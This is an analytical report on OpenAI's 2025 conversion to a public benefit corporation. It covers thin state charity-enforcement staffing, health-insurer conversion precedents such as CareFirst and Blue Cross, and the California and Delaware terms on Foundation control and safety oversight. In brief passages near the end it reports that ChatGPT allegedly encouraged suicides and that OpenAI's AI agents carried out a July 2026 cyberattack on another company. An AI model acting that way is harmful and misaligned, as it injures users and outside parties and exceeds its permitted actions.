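Few states have many people to do this work. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), the most detailed national count but now a decade old, found about 355 staff working on charities in 48 jurisdictions, or roughly seven in each. In 31% of the offices, staffing was equivalent to less than one full-time employee, and only 19% had ten or more. Preliminary findings from the same project, which The NonProfit Times reported, suggested that staffing since 2008 had stayed the same in 53% of offices, grown in 31% and shrunk in 13%.

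Those numbers describe the offices before the present AI boom, and California's is probably among the larger ones. But more recent evidence gives little reason to think the overall situation has improved. Atkins and colleagues reported in 2025 that states' resources for oversight have remained largely static, while the number of public charities has tripled over their own careers. The IRS recognized more than 300,000 new charities between 2020 and 2023.

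More staff may not lead directly to more enforcement. The Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* used the survey to compare each state's staff with its number of charities and suggested that resources might be an important correlate of enforcement. This is only a reasonable guess, because its data did not measure how much enforcement the states did.

California's charity registry, part of the attorney general's office, has recently fallen behind. The disaster-relief charity World Central Kitchen lost its good standing in April 2024 over late filings and paperwork, although nobody had accused it of misusing money. It lost millions of dollars in donations as a result, according to the Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on the registry. A smaller charity in Fresno filed its missing documents in June 2025 and waited until September for the registry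 to update its status. The bill would have treated such charities as in good standing if the registry failed to process a filing within ten days. The complaints came from the bill's supporters, and registry clerks don't investigate billion-dollar restructurings, but the delays suggest that the attorney general has few people to spare.

A small office also relies heavily on the charity for information. The charity writes the periodic reports and supplies most of the contracts, board minutes and valuations used in an investigation. The state can demand documents, but it has to know what to ask for. An appraiser hired by the state would still need the company's forecasts to value a private AI developer. The hospital statute makes the adequacy of the nonprofit's information one of the ten factors, so a hospital that holds back data risks a refusal. An AI lab that did the same would risk a subpoena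 or a lawsuit, which would take more of the state's time than a refusal.

Challenging a conversion in court is expensive. The state would need experts on valuation, corporate governance and perhaps AI, and the company could outspend it on all of them. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) that regulators' depleted budgets would make it hard for them to "weigh in effectively".

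### Politics and the threat to leave

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected, so they answer to the public but are also exposed to pressure. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor when he sued to stop the Hershey trust's sale, which was very unpopular in the town of Hershey because people feared for their jobs. He may well have been right on the law, but he had a strong reason to intervene either way.

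In a case like OpenAI's, the incentives are more mixed. An attorney general may gain votes by standing up to a powerful technology company, but may lose them by driving it out of the state. Bonta's statement lists OpenAI's commitment to "remain right here in California" among the concessions he secured, along with protections for charitable assets and safety. A promise to stay is only worth negotiating for if the company might otherwise leave. It also helps the state's economy more than it helps the charity's beneficiaries, who are no better off with OpenAI in California than in another state.

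The promise to stay in California may have had some legal value, though, because the *Petition for Attorney General Action* based the state's authority largely on OpenAI's presence there. A move elsewhere could have weakened the state's claim to supervise the company's future conduct, so the promise helped keep a second attorney general involved.

A company can reincorporate in another state without moving its staff. Delaware earns a lot of money from incorporation fees, so its officials have their own reason to avoid a reputation for hostility toward business. There is no public evidence that this influenced the review of OpenAI.

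### The case for negotiating

Bonta defended the outcome by saying that a robust investigation and extensive negotiations had produced concessions. His defense has considerable merit, because the challengers had lost both of Delaware's leading cases, *Oberly* and *Denckla*. If an attorney general had sued OpenAI and lost, the recapitalization might have gone through with no conditions, and the next charity to convert would have had a favorable precedent to cite.

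A settlement can also include terms that a judge would be unlikely to impose. A court can protect a charity's property and make its directors do their duty, but it would have little basis for ordering a company to keep its headquarters in the state. Judges are also not well placed to design procedures for supervising AI safety. The attorney general can ask for both kinds of terms in a negotiation, and the company can agree because it wants certainty.

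This defense explains why the states negotiated, but not why they did so much of it in private. California's hospital rules also let the attorney general negotiate conditions, but only after a public meeting where anyone can comment on the deal. The hospital's notice is also in the public file. OpenAI's critics had to argue from blog posts, press reports and leaked terms, and they could not test the valuation. A settlement reached after a public hearing would have had most of the same advantages.

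### Attempts to make the rules stricter

California's legislature briefly considered going further than requiring consent. On March 24, 2025, Assemblymember Diane Papan added new language to AB 501. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill applied to "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period, though it did not name OpenAI. It would have barred these nonprofits from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total and from converting into several other kinds of corporation.

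AB 501 was cruder than the hospital rules because it would have prohibited the transaction outright, whereas a hospital can get consent if it offers a fair price and good terms. The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, according to *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit* by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had signed the same petition. On April 3, ten days after introducing the language, Papan removed all of it without announcement and replaced it with provisions about liens on aircraft, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025).

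After the recapitalization closed, campaigners turned to California's ballot initiative process, which lets citizens put a proposed law to the voters if they collect enough signatures. In December 2025, Poornima Ramarao, the mother of a former OpenAI researcher, filed an initiative that Ballotpedia attributes to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Its first version would have created a board with the power to reverse conversions completed since the start of 2024, including OpenAI's. Johnson (2026) reported for the news site CalMatters that a separate proposal would have given a commission the power to revoke nonprofit conversions.

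Ramarao filed an amended version in January 2026, the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act*. The official summary of this version mentions no power to undo past conversions. Its findings call existing enforcement "sound in principle" but insufficient in practice, and several of its provisions respond to weaknesses in the present system:

- **Control as an asset.** The act would have treated a nonprofit's power to appoint a company's directors as a charitable asset in its own right, separate from its shares. A court would have had to approve any transfer or waiver of that power.
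- **Independent directors.** To count as independent, a director of the nonprofit could not have served on the company's board in the previous three years. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have failed that test.
- **Agreements with the attorney general.** These would have had the force of law, and changing one would have required the consent of the attorney general, a new oversight board and a court.
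- **Private enforcement.** If neither the board nor the attorney general was pursuing a violation, a member of the public could have sued and kept 25% to 50% of the money awarded.

An entity that broke its agreement with the attorney general would have faced the heaviest penalty, at least the fair market value of all its assets, to be spent on the original charity's mission. For OpenAI this would have meant hundreds of billions of dollars, so much that a court might have hesitated to impose it.

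The act also reached well beyond charity law. A covered company would have needed approval from the act's seven-member board for any material expansion of its AI capabilities. This requirement would have applied to OpenAI but not to competitors that had never been charities. The Legislative Analyst's Office said it was unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every provision. It expected the new system to cost millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly low hundreds of millions, mostly covered by fees and penalties on the companies. It also warned that companies might change their operations in California, which would affect tax revenue.

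The initiative needed 546,651 signatures by August 3 to reach the ballot, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). On August 14, 2026, the state elections analyst Joan Hackeling (2026) announced in *Initiative*, a memorandum to county officials, that the petition had failed because its backers had submitted too few.

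## What happened when nonprofit health insurers and hospitals converted?

In the 1990s and 2000s, many nonprofit health insurers and hospitals in the United States became for-profit companies or sold themselves to one. In the best-known cases, the first amount offered to the public was far too low. After rival bidders, consumer groups or regulators objected to two California deals, charities received about three times the original offer in one case and about thirty times in the other. Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected a third deal, and two states fought over the proceeds of a fourth.

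When a nonprofit health insurer or hospital converted, its value usually went to a new grant-making charity called a conversion foundation. *Health Philanthropy*, from the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy, reported that California alone had more than 20 of these foundations with over $7 billion, more than half of the national total. Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, regional health insurers that share a brand, converted in more than a dozen states, according to *In This Issue* (Gray, 2003).

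| Case | First offer | What the authorities did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Net (California, 1992) | $108 million | The state negotiated a higher payment | $300 million plus interest for the California Wellness Foundation |
| Blue Cross of California (1996) | $100 million | The state rejected the offer | Over $3.2 billion for the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation |
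| CareFirst (Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., 2003) | $1.3 billion | Maryland refused the sale | No conversion and no payment |
| Health Midwest (Missouri and Kansas, 2003) | $925 million | Missouri negotiated and Kansas went to court | $1.125 billion, with the net proceeds split 80/20 between two foundations |

### Health Net

Health Net was a health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that covers care from its own network of doctors and hospitals. California let a nonprofit HMO become a for-profit company if it gave its fair market value to charity and the state's Department of Corporations approved.

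In 1991, 32 Health Net managers proposed to buy the company for $108 million. They would put in only $1.5 million, and Health Net would pay the rest over 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. Almost all of the price would thus have come from the company's own future earnings. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had arrived at the price by following the department's general guidelines, the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* reported.

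Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, objected that this would shortchange the public. Health Net raised its figure to $127 million, but outside companies were offering up to $300 million. Members of the buyout team dominated the board, which shunned those offers (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The investment bank Salomon Brothers valued Health Net at $250 million to $300 million, according to a later review by the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003).

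In February 1992 California's corporations commissioner, Thomas Sayles, announced a settlement under which Health Net would pay the new California Wellness Foundation $75 million immediately and $225 million later, with interest (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The total matched the highest rival bid, which had probably given the state a figure the managers could not easily dismiss. Qual-Med, a rejected bidder, spent the next year in court arguing that Sayles had still undervalued Health Net (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

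Health Net's later history partly supports that complaint. Staff of a large California conversion foundation wrote for Grantmakers In Health that the deal was worth about $350 million at first and more than $1 billion after later mergers. The foundation presumably had a stake in the company as well, because a fixed debt wouldn't have grown with the mergers. The increase shows how much a charity can gain from receiving part of its payment in shares, but it doesn't prove that the 1992 price was wrong, because nobody could have counted on those mergers.

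Health Net is also only one case, and it became famous because its first offer was so low. Finding out how often charities were underpaid would require comparing prices with later market values across a broad sample of conversions, including uncontested ones.

### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California is the closest health-care precedent for OpenAI, because it also moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary and kept control. The subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, took over most of Blue Cross's private health coverage and sold shares to the public, which brought Blue Cross $517 million. Nonprofits that converted normally had to give their full value to charity, but Blue Cross itself had not converted, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*.

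The state won some concessions at this stage. Blue Cross dropped a stock-option plan for its managers after talks with the Department of Corporations (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The following year it agreed to make charitable contributions, which headed off a bill that would have required them (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

Blue Cross offered contributions of $100 million. Gary Mendoza, by then the corporations commissioner, refused because the sum was far below the value the company had built up as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. Blue Cross still owned 80% of WellPoint in 1996. If public investors paid $517 million for the other 20%, Blue Cross's stake was worth about $2.1 billion at the same share price, roughly 20 times the offer.

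Regulators eventually required Blue Cross to dedicate the entire stake to charity. The companies did this in 1996 through a transaction that they, like OpenAI, called a recapitalization (Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan*, 1996). Consumer Reports puts the final amount at over $3.2 billion, in cash and shares. The state hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on setting up the two foundations that received the money. Both foundations still operate, and The California Endowment now has more than $3 billion in assets.

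OpenAI's lawyers called the health conversions of the 1990s irrelevant because OpenAI's nonprofit was keeping control. The Blue Cross case partly supports them, since the state accepted modest contributions while Blue Cross remained a nonprofit in charge of its subsidiary, and required full payment only when it converted. But Blue Cross still owned 80% of the subsidiary's shares by then, so the public could still claim most of the value. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% after OpenAI's recapitalization. OpenAI's greater need for outside money explains part of the difference, but a regulator who waits for a formal conversion may find that the charity owns much less of the business.

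### CareFirst

CareFirst was the nonprofit parent of the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C. In January 2002 it applied to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, by then a large national insurer, for $1.3 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the application in March 2003, after more than 100 hours of testimony and a review of over 85,000 pages of documents. Unless another source is named, the details below come from his findings, which the Maryland Insurance Administration published in full.

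#### The price

CareFirst invited only two bidders, WellPoint and Trigon, a Virginia insurer. WellPoint opened at $1.2 billion, and CareFirst told it the bid was not competitive. Trigon opened at $1.3 billion, and CareFirst never asked it for more. Timothy Nolan, a senior vice president at Trigon, testified that the company would have paid more. WellPoint then matched Trigon's price.

Larsen concluded that the auction seemed "designed to end in a tie". Equal bids let the board choose a buyer on other grounds, such as the chief executive's future role. A banker working on the sale had written in his notes, "how do we go about not choosing highest bidder?"

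The board had no formal valuation before the bidding. Afterwards it relied on its investment bank's opinion that the price was fair, but the bank's $13 million fee depended largely on reaching that conclusion. CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews, testified that he had expected the regulators to set the final value. Larsen thought that expectation unreasonable. He wrote that an expert can check whether a price is too low, but that there is no formula for how much extra a particular buyer would pay for a strategic advantage.

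The state's adviser, Blackstone, valued CareFirst by four methods in August 2002 and got results from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. Over the next six months, similar insurers' shares fell from about 17 times expected earnings to about 13 times. Blackstone lowered its range to $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, still above WellPoint's final offer of $1.37 billion. Larsen treated the new range as a minimum because a proper auction might have brought in more. The Maryland General Assembly cited other independent estimates of $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion.

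#### The bonuses

The original deal included $68 million in payments to CareFirst's executives. WellPoint's chief executive testified that his company had objected but that CareFirst had made the bonuses a condition of the sale. Trigon's Nolan testified that he had told CareFirst the bonuses were "greedy, stupid and illegal", though a CareFirst executive disputed that he had put it so strongly.

In January 2003 the companies revised the payments, and WellPoint raised its price by about the same amount. This is unusually direct evidence that insiders' pay had come out of the charity's share. (Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future*, 2003, gives a higher figure of $119 million for the executives' potential gain.)

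The revised deal still offered retention bonuses to executives who stayed with WellPoint for two years. A 2002 Maryland law, passed in response to the CareFirst controversy, barred a nonprofit's officers from receiving anything from a sale except pay for continued employment. Larsen found that the bonuses broke this law because the executives would already receive salaries and other benefits for their work. That violation alone was enough to block the deal.

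#### The burden of proof and the aftermath

Maryland's conversion statute required the companies to show that the sale was in the public interest. WellPoint withheld data on how it set premiums and chose whom to insure, so Larsen could not tell whether the sale would make insurance harder to get. He counted the missing data against the companies. He also rejected the board's argument that WellPoint would protect jobs better than Trigon, because CareFirst's purpose was to provide coverage at "minimum cost and expense", not to preserve employment.

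WellPoint did not appeal Maryland's rejection (Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Won’t Appeal Maryland Rejection*, 2003). Maryland's legislature replaced CareFirst's board and barred the company from converting for five years. That October, the insurance commissioner in Washington, D.C., ordered CareFirst to ignore the Maryland law, according to Capital News Service.

The refusal preserved the charity but produced no money for a foundation. Larsen acknowledged that a better sale had become less likely, because the controversy might scare off other bidders and a competitor had already bought Trigon.

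### Health Midwest

Health Midwest, a nonprofit system with 11 hospitals and other facilities in Missouri and Kansas, ran a much better auction than CareFirst. HCA, a for-profit hospital chain, bid $925 million in September 2002 and raised its offer to $1.125 billion in October, $143 million more than the runner-up's bid. The October offer was near the top of the range that Health Midwest's financial adviser considered fair.

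Missouri and Kansas fought over who would get the roughly $700 million left after the hospitals' bonds were repaid. In January 2003 Health Midwest agreed with Missouri's attorney general, Jay Nixon, to create a single foundation. Its board would have 15 members from Missouri and four from Kansas, and as little as 10% of its spending would have to benefit Kansans.

Three days later, Kansas passed a law that would have moved the system's Kansas hospital assets to a new foundation, with a board appointed by the state's elected officials.

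The District Court of Kansas, a state trial court, settled the dispute within weeks in *Health Midwest v. Kline* (2003). It approved the price and struck down the new Kansas law because the law took a nonprofit's property without compensation. But the judge refused to let the Kansas hospital corporations merge into the Missouri parent. Health Midwest's own executive committee had decided that Kansas's fair share was 20%, so accepting a plan that might give Kansas half as much was a breach of duty. The judge allowed the sale on condition that a Kansas nonprofit received 20% of the net proceeds.

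This decision is useful to OpenAI's critics because it relied on the "special duty" to a charity's purpose from Delaware's *Oberly v. Kirby*. That principle helped the Kansas attorney general win one point, but he lost nearly all the others. The judge rejected his objection that HCA had promised too little care for the poor, treating it as a disagreement over contract terms. The decision also came from a Kansas trial court, so it doesn't bind judges in Delaware or California.

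HCA had promised in its agreement with Nixon to spend $450 million on the hospitals over five years (KCUR, 2017). The Missouri foundation that received 80% of the proceeds, now called Health Forward, sued HCA in 2009 for breaking its commitments. The smaller Kansas foundation declined to join. HCA settled the claim over charitable care for $15 million in 2015 and the claim over hospital improvements in 2017, about 14 years after the sale. Health Forward received $175 million in total (Health Forward Foundation, *Health Forward, HCA agree on settlement to resolve litigation*).

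### What carries over to AI labs

The health cases suggest that regulators shouldn't put much trust in a valuation the converting organization arranged. A reputable firm produced Health Net's $108 million figure, but the state ended up with nearly three times as much. Rival bids were better evidence. Qual-Med wanted Health Net for itself, but its offer helped show that the managers' price was too low. By the same reasoning, a regulator could treat Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the OpenAI nonprofit's assets as some evidence of their value without accepting that Musk was acting in the public interest.

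An AI lab is harder to price than a health insurer. Health insurers had listed competitors, long financial records and fairly predictable revenue. Even so, the top of Blackstone's first valuation range for CareFirst was two-thirds higher than the bottom. A private AI developer has fewer closely comparable companies, and much of its value depends on products that don't exist yet.

The law also gave health regulators more power than California's attorney general has over an AI lab. Larsen could refuse the CareFirst sale because the companies had failed to prove their case, but the attorney general has no such veto. Larsen's factual findings are still a good guide to what to look for, especially a board that negotiates without first getting a valuation, or managers who stand to gain from the deal.

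The biggest difference is that health charities usually gave up control in return for money, while the OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company. The new health foundations were independent of the companies and had a strong reason to hold them to their promises, as Health Forward did with HCA. The OpenAI Foundation's control gives it more say over AI than any grant-maker would have, but if the company broke a promise, the Foundation would have to take action against its own subsidiary. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the subsidiary's board when the deal closed.

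Money is also a better substitute for some missions than for others. A health foundation can at least pay for clinics and treatment, although what it can fund is limited. Consultants working for Maryland estimated that a $1 billion endowment from the CareFirst sale would provide roughly $40 million a year. With federal matching funds, they estimated, that would be enough to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to between 17,000 and 32,000 more adults. One of the consultants testified that a foundation's revenue could be a "drop in the bucket" compared with total health spending. A charity set up to influence how a company develops AGI would have an even harder time using grants to regain that influence.

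## What did California and Delaware require of OpenAI in 2025?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's recapitalization go ahead on condition that its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to choose the company's directors and to stop unsafe releases. OpenAI also had to give the Foundation free access to its technology and staff, and to report regularly to the states. These terms gave the Foundation far more power than OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have. But most of the terms work only if the Foundation's directors are willing to overrule a company whose board nearly all of them also sit on.

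### Two documents with nearly the same terms

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, has 28 numbered paragraphs. Its only parties are Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofit, although many of the promises concern what the new PBC will do. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, a subsidiary of the nonprofit, signed on the nonprofit's behalf.

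OpenAI formally notified California of the deal on October 10 and 13. The deal closed on October 28, 18 days after the first notice. If the state's 20-day rule applied, Bonta presumably waived the last two days.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced her Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025. She had opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction. This gave Delaware its own advice on the price, but Jennings's announcement includes no valuation from Moelis and no opinion on whether the exchange was fair. In California, Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable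 from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, rather than on a finding by the state.

The two documents largely match. Not For Private Gain (2026) lists a Delaware counterpart for nearly every promise OpenAI made to California. The exceptions concern California's own interests and require OpenAI to keep both headquarters in the state, hold charitable assets there for the benefit of Californians, and warn the state's attorney general before moving either headquarters out.

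The headquarters promise is subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. Sam Altman wrote after the deal that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an analysis by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that executives had told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave.

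### Control of the company

The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states its mission
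- agree to a "deemed liquidation event" (usually a merger or a sale of the company) or sell material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares

The Foundation can remove directors and is the only one that can appoint them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that, under the PBC's certificate, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. With the Foundation holding 26% at closing, and assuming one vote per share, removing a director it supported would have taken about 90% of the other shares, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would then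 have chosen the replacement. The threat to the Foundation's control is small for now but will grow if new share issues dilute its stake.

The PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and the PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow in carrying out that mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise doesn't legally bind the PBC because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The California memorandum also doesn't require OpenAI to get the Foundation's approval or notify the state before rewriting the Charter.

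### Safety decisions

The states required the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, rather than balance it against shareholders' interests as they otherwise must. This rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked the states to make the certificate put the mission first for every decision. The rule protects a director who delays a profitable product for safety reasons from being accused of neglecting the shareholders. It doesn't explicitly cover other decisions on which profit and mission could conflict, such as what the company lobbies for.

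The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over the company's products. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and can require changes or halt a release even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company therefore can't avoid the committee's control by setting lenient thresholds.

The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post at closing. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and must be given the information its directors regularly receive.

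Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the committee's authority extends. The memorandum does not define "safety and security". It refers to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024, and to a contract that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety decisions, consistent with its earlier practice. OpenAI had to give the contract to Bonta, but had published neither document by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

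Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no pushback. This is better than never having intervened, but without the dates or reasons, it is hard to tell how much the company gave up.

The states also sought protection for young users. According to Obsolete, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025 about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, and called the deaths "unacceptable". The clause they later obtained is weak because it only commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" against risks to teenagers and others, and sets no standard for judging whether those measures are enough.

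### Research, technology and staff

The PBC must give the Foundation the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. These can include advanced research, intellectual property, AI models, operational support and employee time. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The PBC cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

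On paper this is one of the strongest terms, since a charity can't supervise an AI developer without people who understand the technology and can examine it. The main restriction is that any access to research and intellectual property must preserve their commercial value, so the Foundation presumably couldn't publish the company's trade secrets.

### What OpenAI must tell the states

Senior PBC officials must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission, although Delaware does not normally require PBCs to report publicly.

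The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares in some other way
- the move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all the material facts. If it doesn't, the state can treat it as never filed, which should discourage OpenAI from trying to start the notice period with a vague letter. Bonta can hire experts to review the change and recover reasonable costs from the Foundation, so the charity pays even if the PBC proposed the change.

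Three weeks is a short time to review a complex transaction. California allows 90 days or more for a hospital sale, and Maryland spent about 14 months on its review of CareFirst's case. If Bonta opposed a change, he could not veto it and would probably have to ask a court for an injunction before the 21 days ran out.

The expert clause covers only those four changes, so Bonta would have to pay from his office's budget for a specialist to check whether the Safety and Security Committee was doing its job.

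### What "no objection" means

By not objecting, the states promised not to challenge the deal, but they did not certify that it was lawful. News reports blurred the difference. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, for example, described both states as "blessing" OpenAI's new structure.

Lovely wrote that the legal experts he had interviewed over the previous year thought OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission. Neither attorney general sued, so OpenAI never had to prove this to a judge.

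The California memorandum also states that it does not determine any party's rights in other litigation. Elon Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the day after the deal closed that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He was right that their agreement with OpenAI did not end Musk's case, but that does not show whether OpenAI had broken the law.

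The states could have asked a court to enter the terms as a consent judgment, an order that both sides accept. Breaking a promise could then have been contempt of court. Because they did not, an attorney general who wants to enforce the memorandum has to start a new case.

### How binding are the terms?

The memorandum is still more than a statement of good intentions. Both sides agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes, so the nonprofit, a Delaware corporation, can't easily argue that California's courts have no power over it. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent, so it should outlast Bonta's time in office. But a successor could agree to end it without asking a court or holding a public hearing.

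Delaware law still governs what the Foundation's directors owe the charity. A San Francisco judge might therefore have to apply *Oberly v. Kirby* to decide whether the directors had put the mission first.

The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms. If OpenAI missed a meeting or published an empty annual report, Bonta could ask the court to order it to comply, but he would first have to show a breach. Several promises are vague enough to make that difficult. For example, executives must be "available to meet", and the company's governance guidelines must be "robust".

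California later sued the Foundation and the PBC over a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. California did not present the case as a breach of the memorandum.

Because the PBC did not sign the memorandum, it could argue that the contract does not bind it directly. The state's simplest way to enforce a promise about the PBC's conduct would probably be to sue the Foundation and ask the court to order the Foundation to use its control over the PBC. The Foundation also has rights under the PBC's certificate and the two companies' contracts. In either case, the state has to work through the Foundation's board, which may not want a dispute with the PBC.

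#### Could the Foundation give up control?

The Foundation can appoint directors and use its approval rights only while it holds the Class N shares. The memorandum leaves the decision to give up those shares, "if ever", to the Foundation's own board, and does not list giving them up among the four changes that require notice.

Surrendering the Class N shares would probably count as a change of control of the PBC, because those shares give the Foundation its control. If so, Bonta would get 21 days' advance notice. But the memorandum does not define "change of control", and the notice rule applies when the Foundation is "consenting to" one. That wording fits a sale of the company better than the Foundation handing back its own shares. Not For Private Gain describes the rule as covering any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights over the PBC, which is sensible but broader than the text.

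Ordinary charity law gives the attorney general better protection. Control of a leading AI developer is a valuable asset, and directors who gave it up for nothing would have trouble showing they had been loyal to the mission. The states could have avoided the uncertainty by adding the surrender of control to the list or by requiring court approval for it.

#### What if OpenAI withheld information?

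Bonta relied on documents and assurances from OpenAI when he agreed not to object, and his agreement was conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts. He also reserved all his rights. If OpenAI misled the state, his promise not to object should no longer hold.

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of California civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the deal. One of its members said evidence increasingly suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts when it sought Bonta's agreement. The coalition pointed to the record of the *Musk v. Altman* trial and asked for an independent valuation and a review of the Foundation's governance. It did not identify a specific withheld fact in its announcement.

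Undoing the recapitalization would be difficult even with strong evidence. Investors and employees have held the new shares since October 2025, and a court would hesitate to take them from people who had done nothing wrong. The condition is probably more useful as leverage for better terms or more money for the charity.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

At closing, the Foundation had nine directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If a PBC director neglected the mission, the Foundation's board would have to vote on removing that person, and eight of the nine voters would be judging themselves or a fellow PBC director.

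The overlap weakens several other terms. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on which resources the Foundation needs, but most of its members are also directors of the company that must supply them. The chair is the only member of the Safety and Security Committee who must stay off the PBC's board, and at closing all the other members sat on both boards. The states required annual training for directors who serve on both boards, but the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

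Not For Private Gain argued that keeping the two roles apart would be hard even for well-informed directors acting in good faith. If the directors became loyal mainly to the PBC, the Class N shares would protect them from big shareholders such as Microsoft instead of protecting the public. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. The same shares can both protect the public and block a takeover, but the report does not prove that OpenAI kept nonprofit control to block one.

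The overlap may be less damaging than it looks. A single board governed both the nonprofit and its business before the recapitalization, so shared directors were not new. Sitting on the PBC's board also gives Foundation directors more knowledge of the company. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission partly solves the problem, because the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

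But the single board of the old structure had to put the mission first in every decision. Most Foundation directors now also sit on the PBC's board, where they must usually weigh shareholders' interests as well. An attorney general could sue them for neglecting the mission, but judges are reluctant to second-guess decisions that look reasonable, and a director with two roles can often give a reason that suits both. A Foundation director can also stay informed without joining the company's board, as Kolter can through his right to observe PBC meetings.

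The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but it mostly defines that as independent of management and lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. The OpenAI Files, a project by two watchdog groups, reported that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or stood to benefit from its commercial activity. Altman is not independent because he is an employee. If the other three aren't either, half of the eight PBC directors at closing were not independent, and the board had no independent majority.

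The states did require a little more separation. Within a year, one Foundation director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI filled that seat in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, found that two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not sit on the PBC's board. The other nine can outvote them. A majority of Foundation-only directors would have been a much better safeguard, and the states' published terms did not prevent OpenAI from appointing one.

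### How critics judged the deal

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" over OpenAI's first plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission. Its November 2025 assessment compared the new structure with the December 2024 plan and the previous structure. The table below gives its conclusions on governance.

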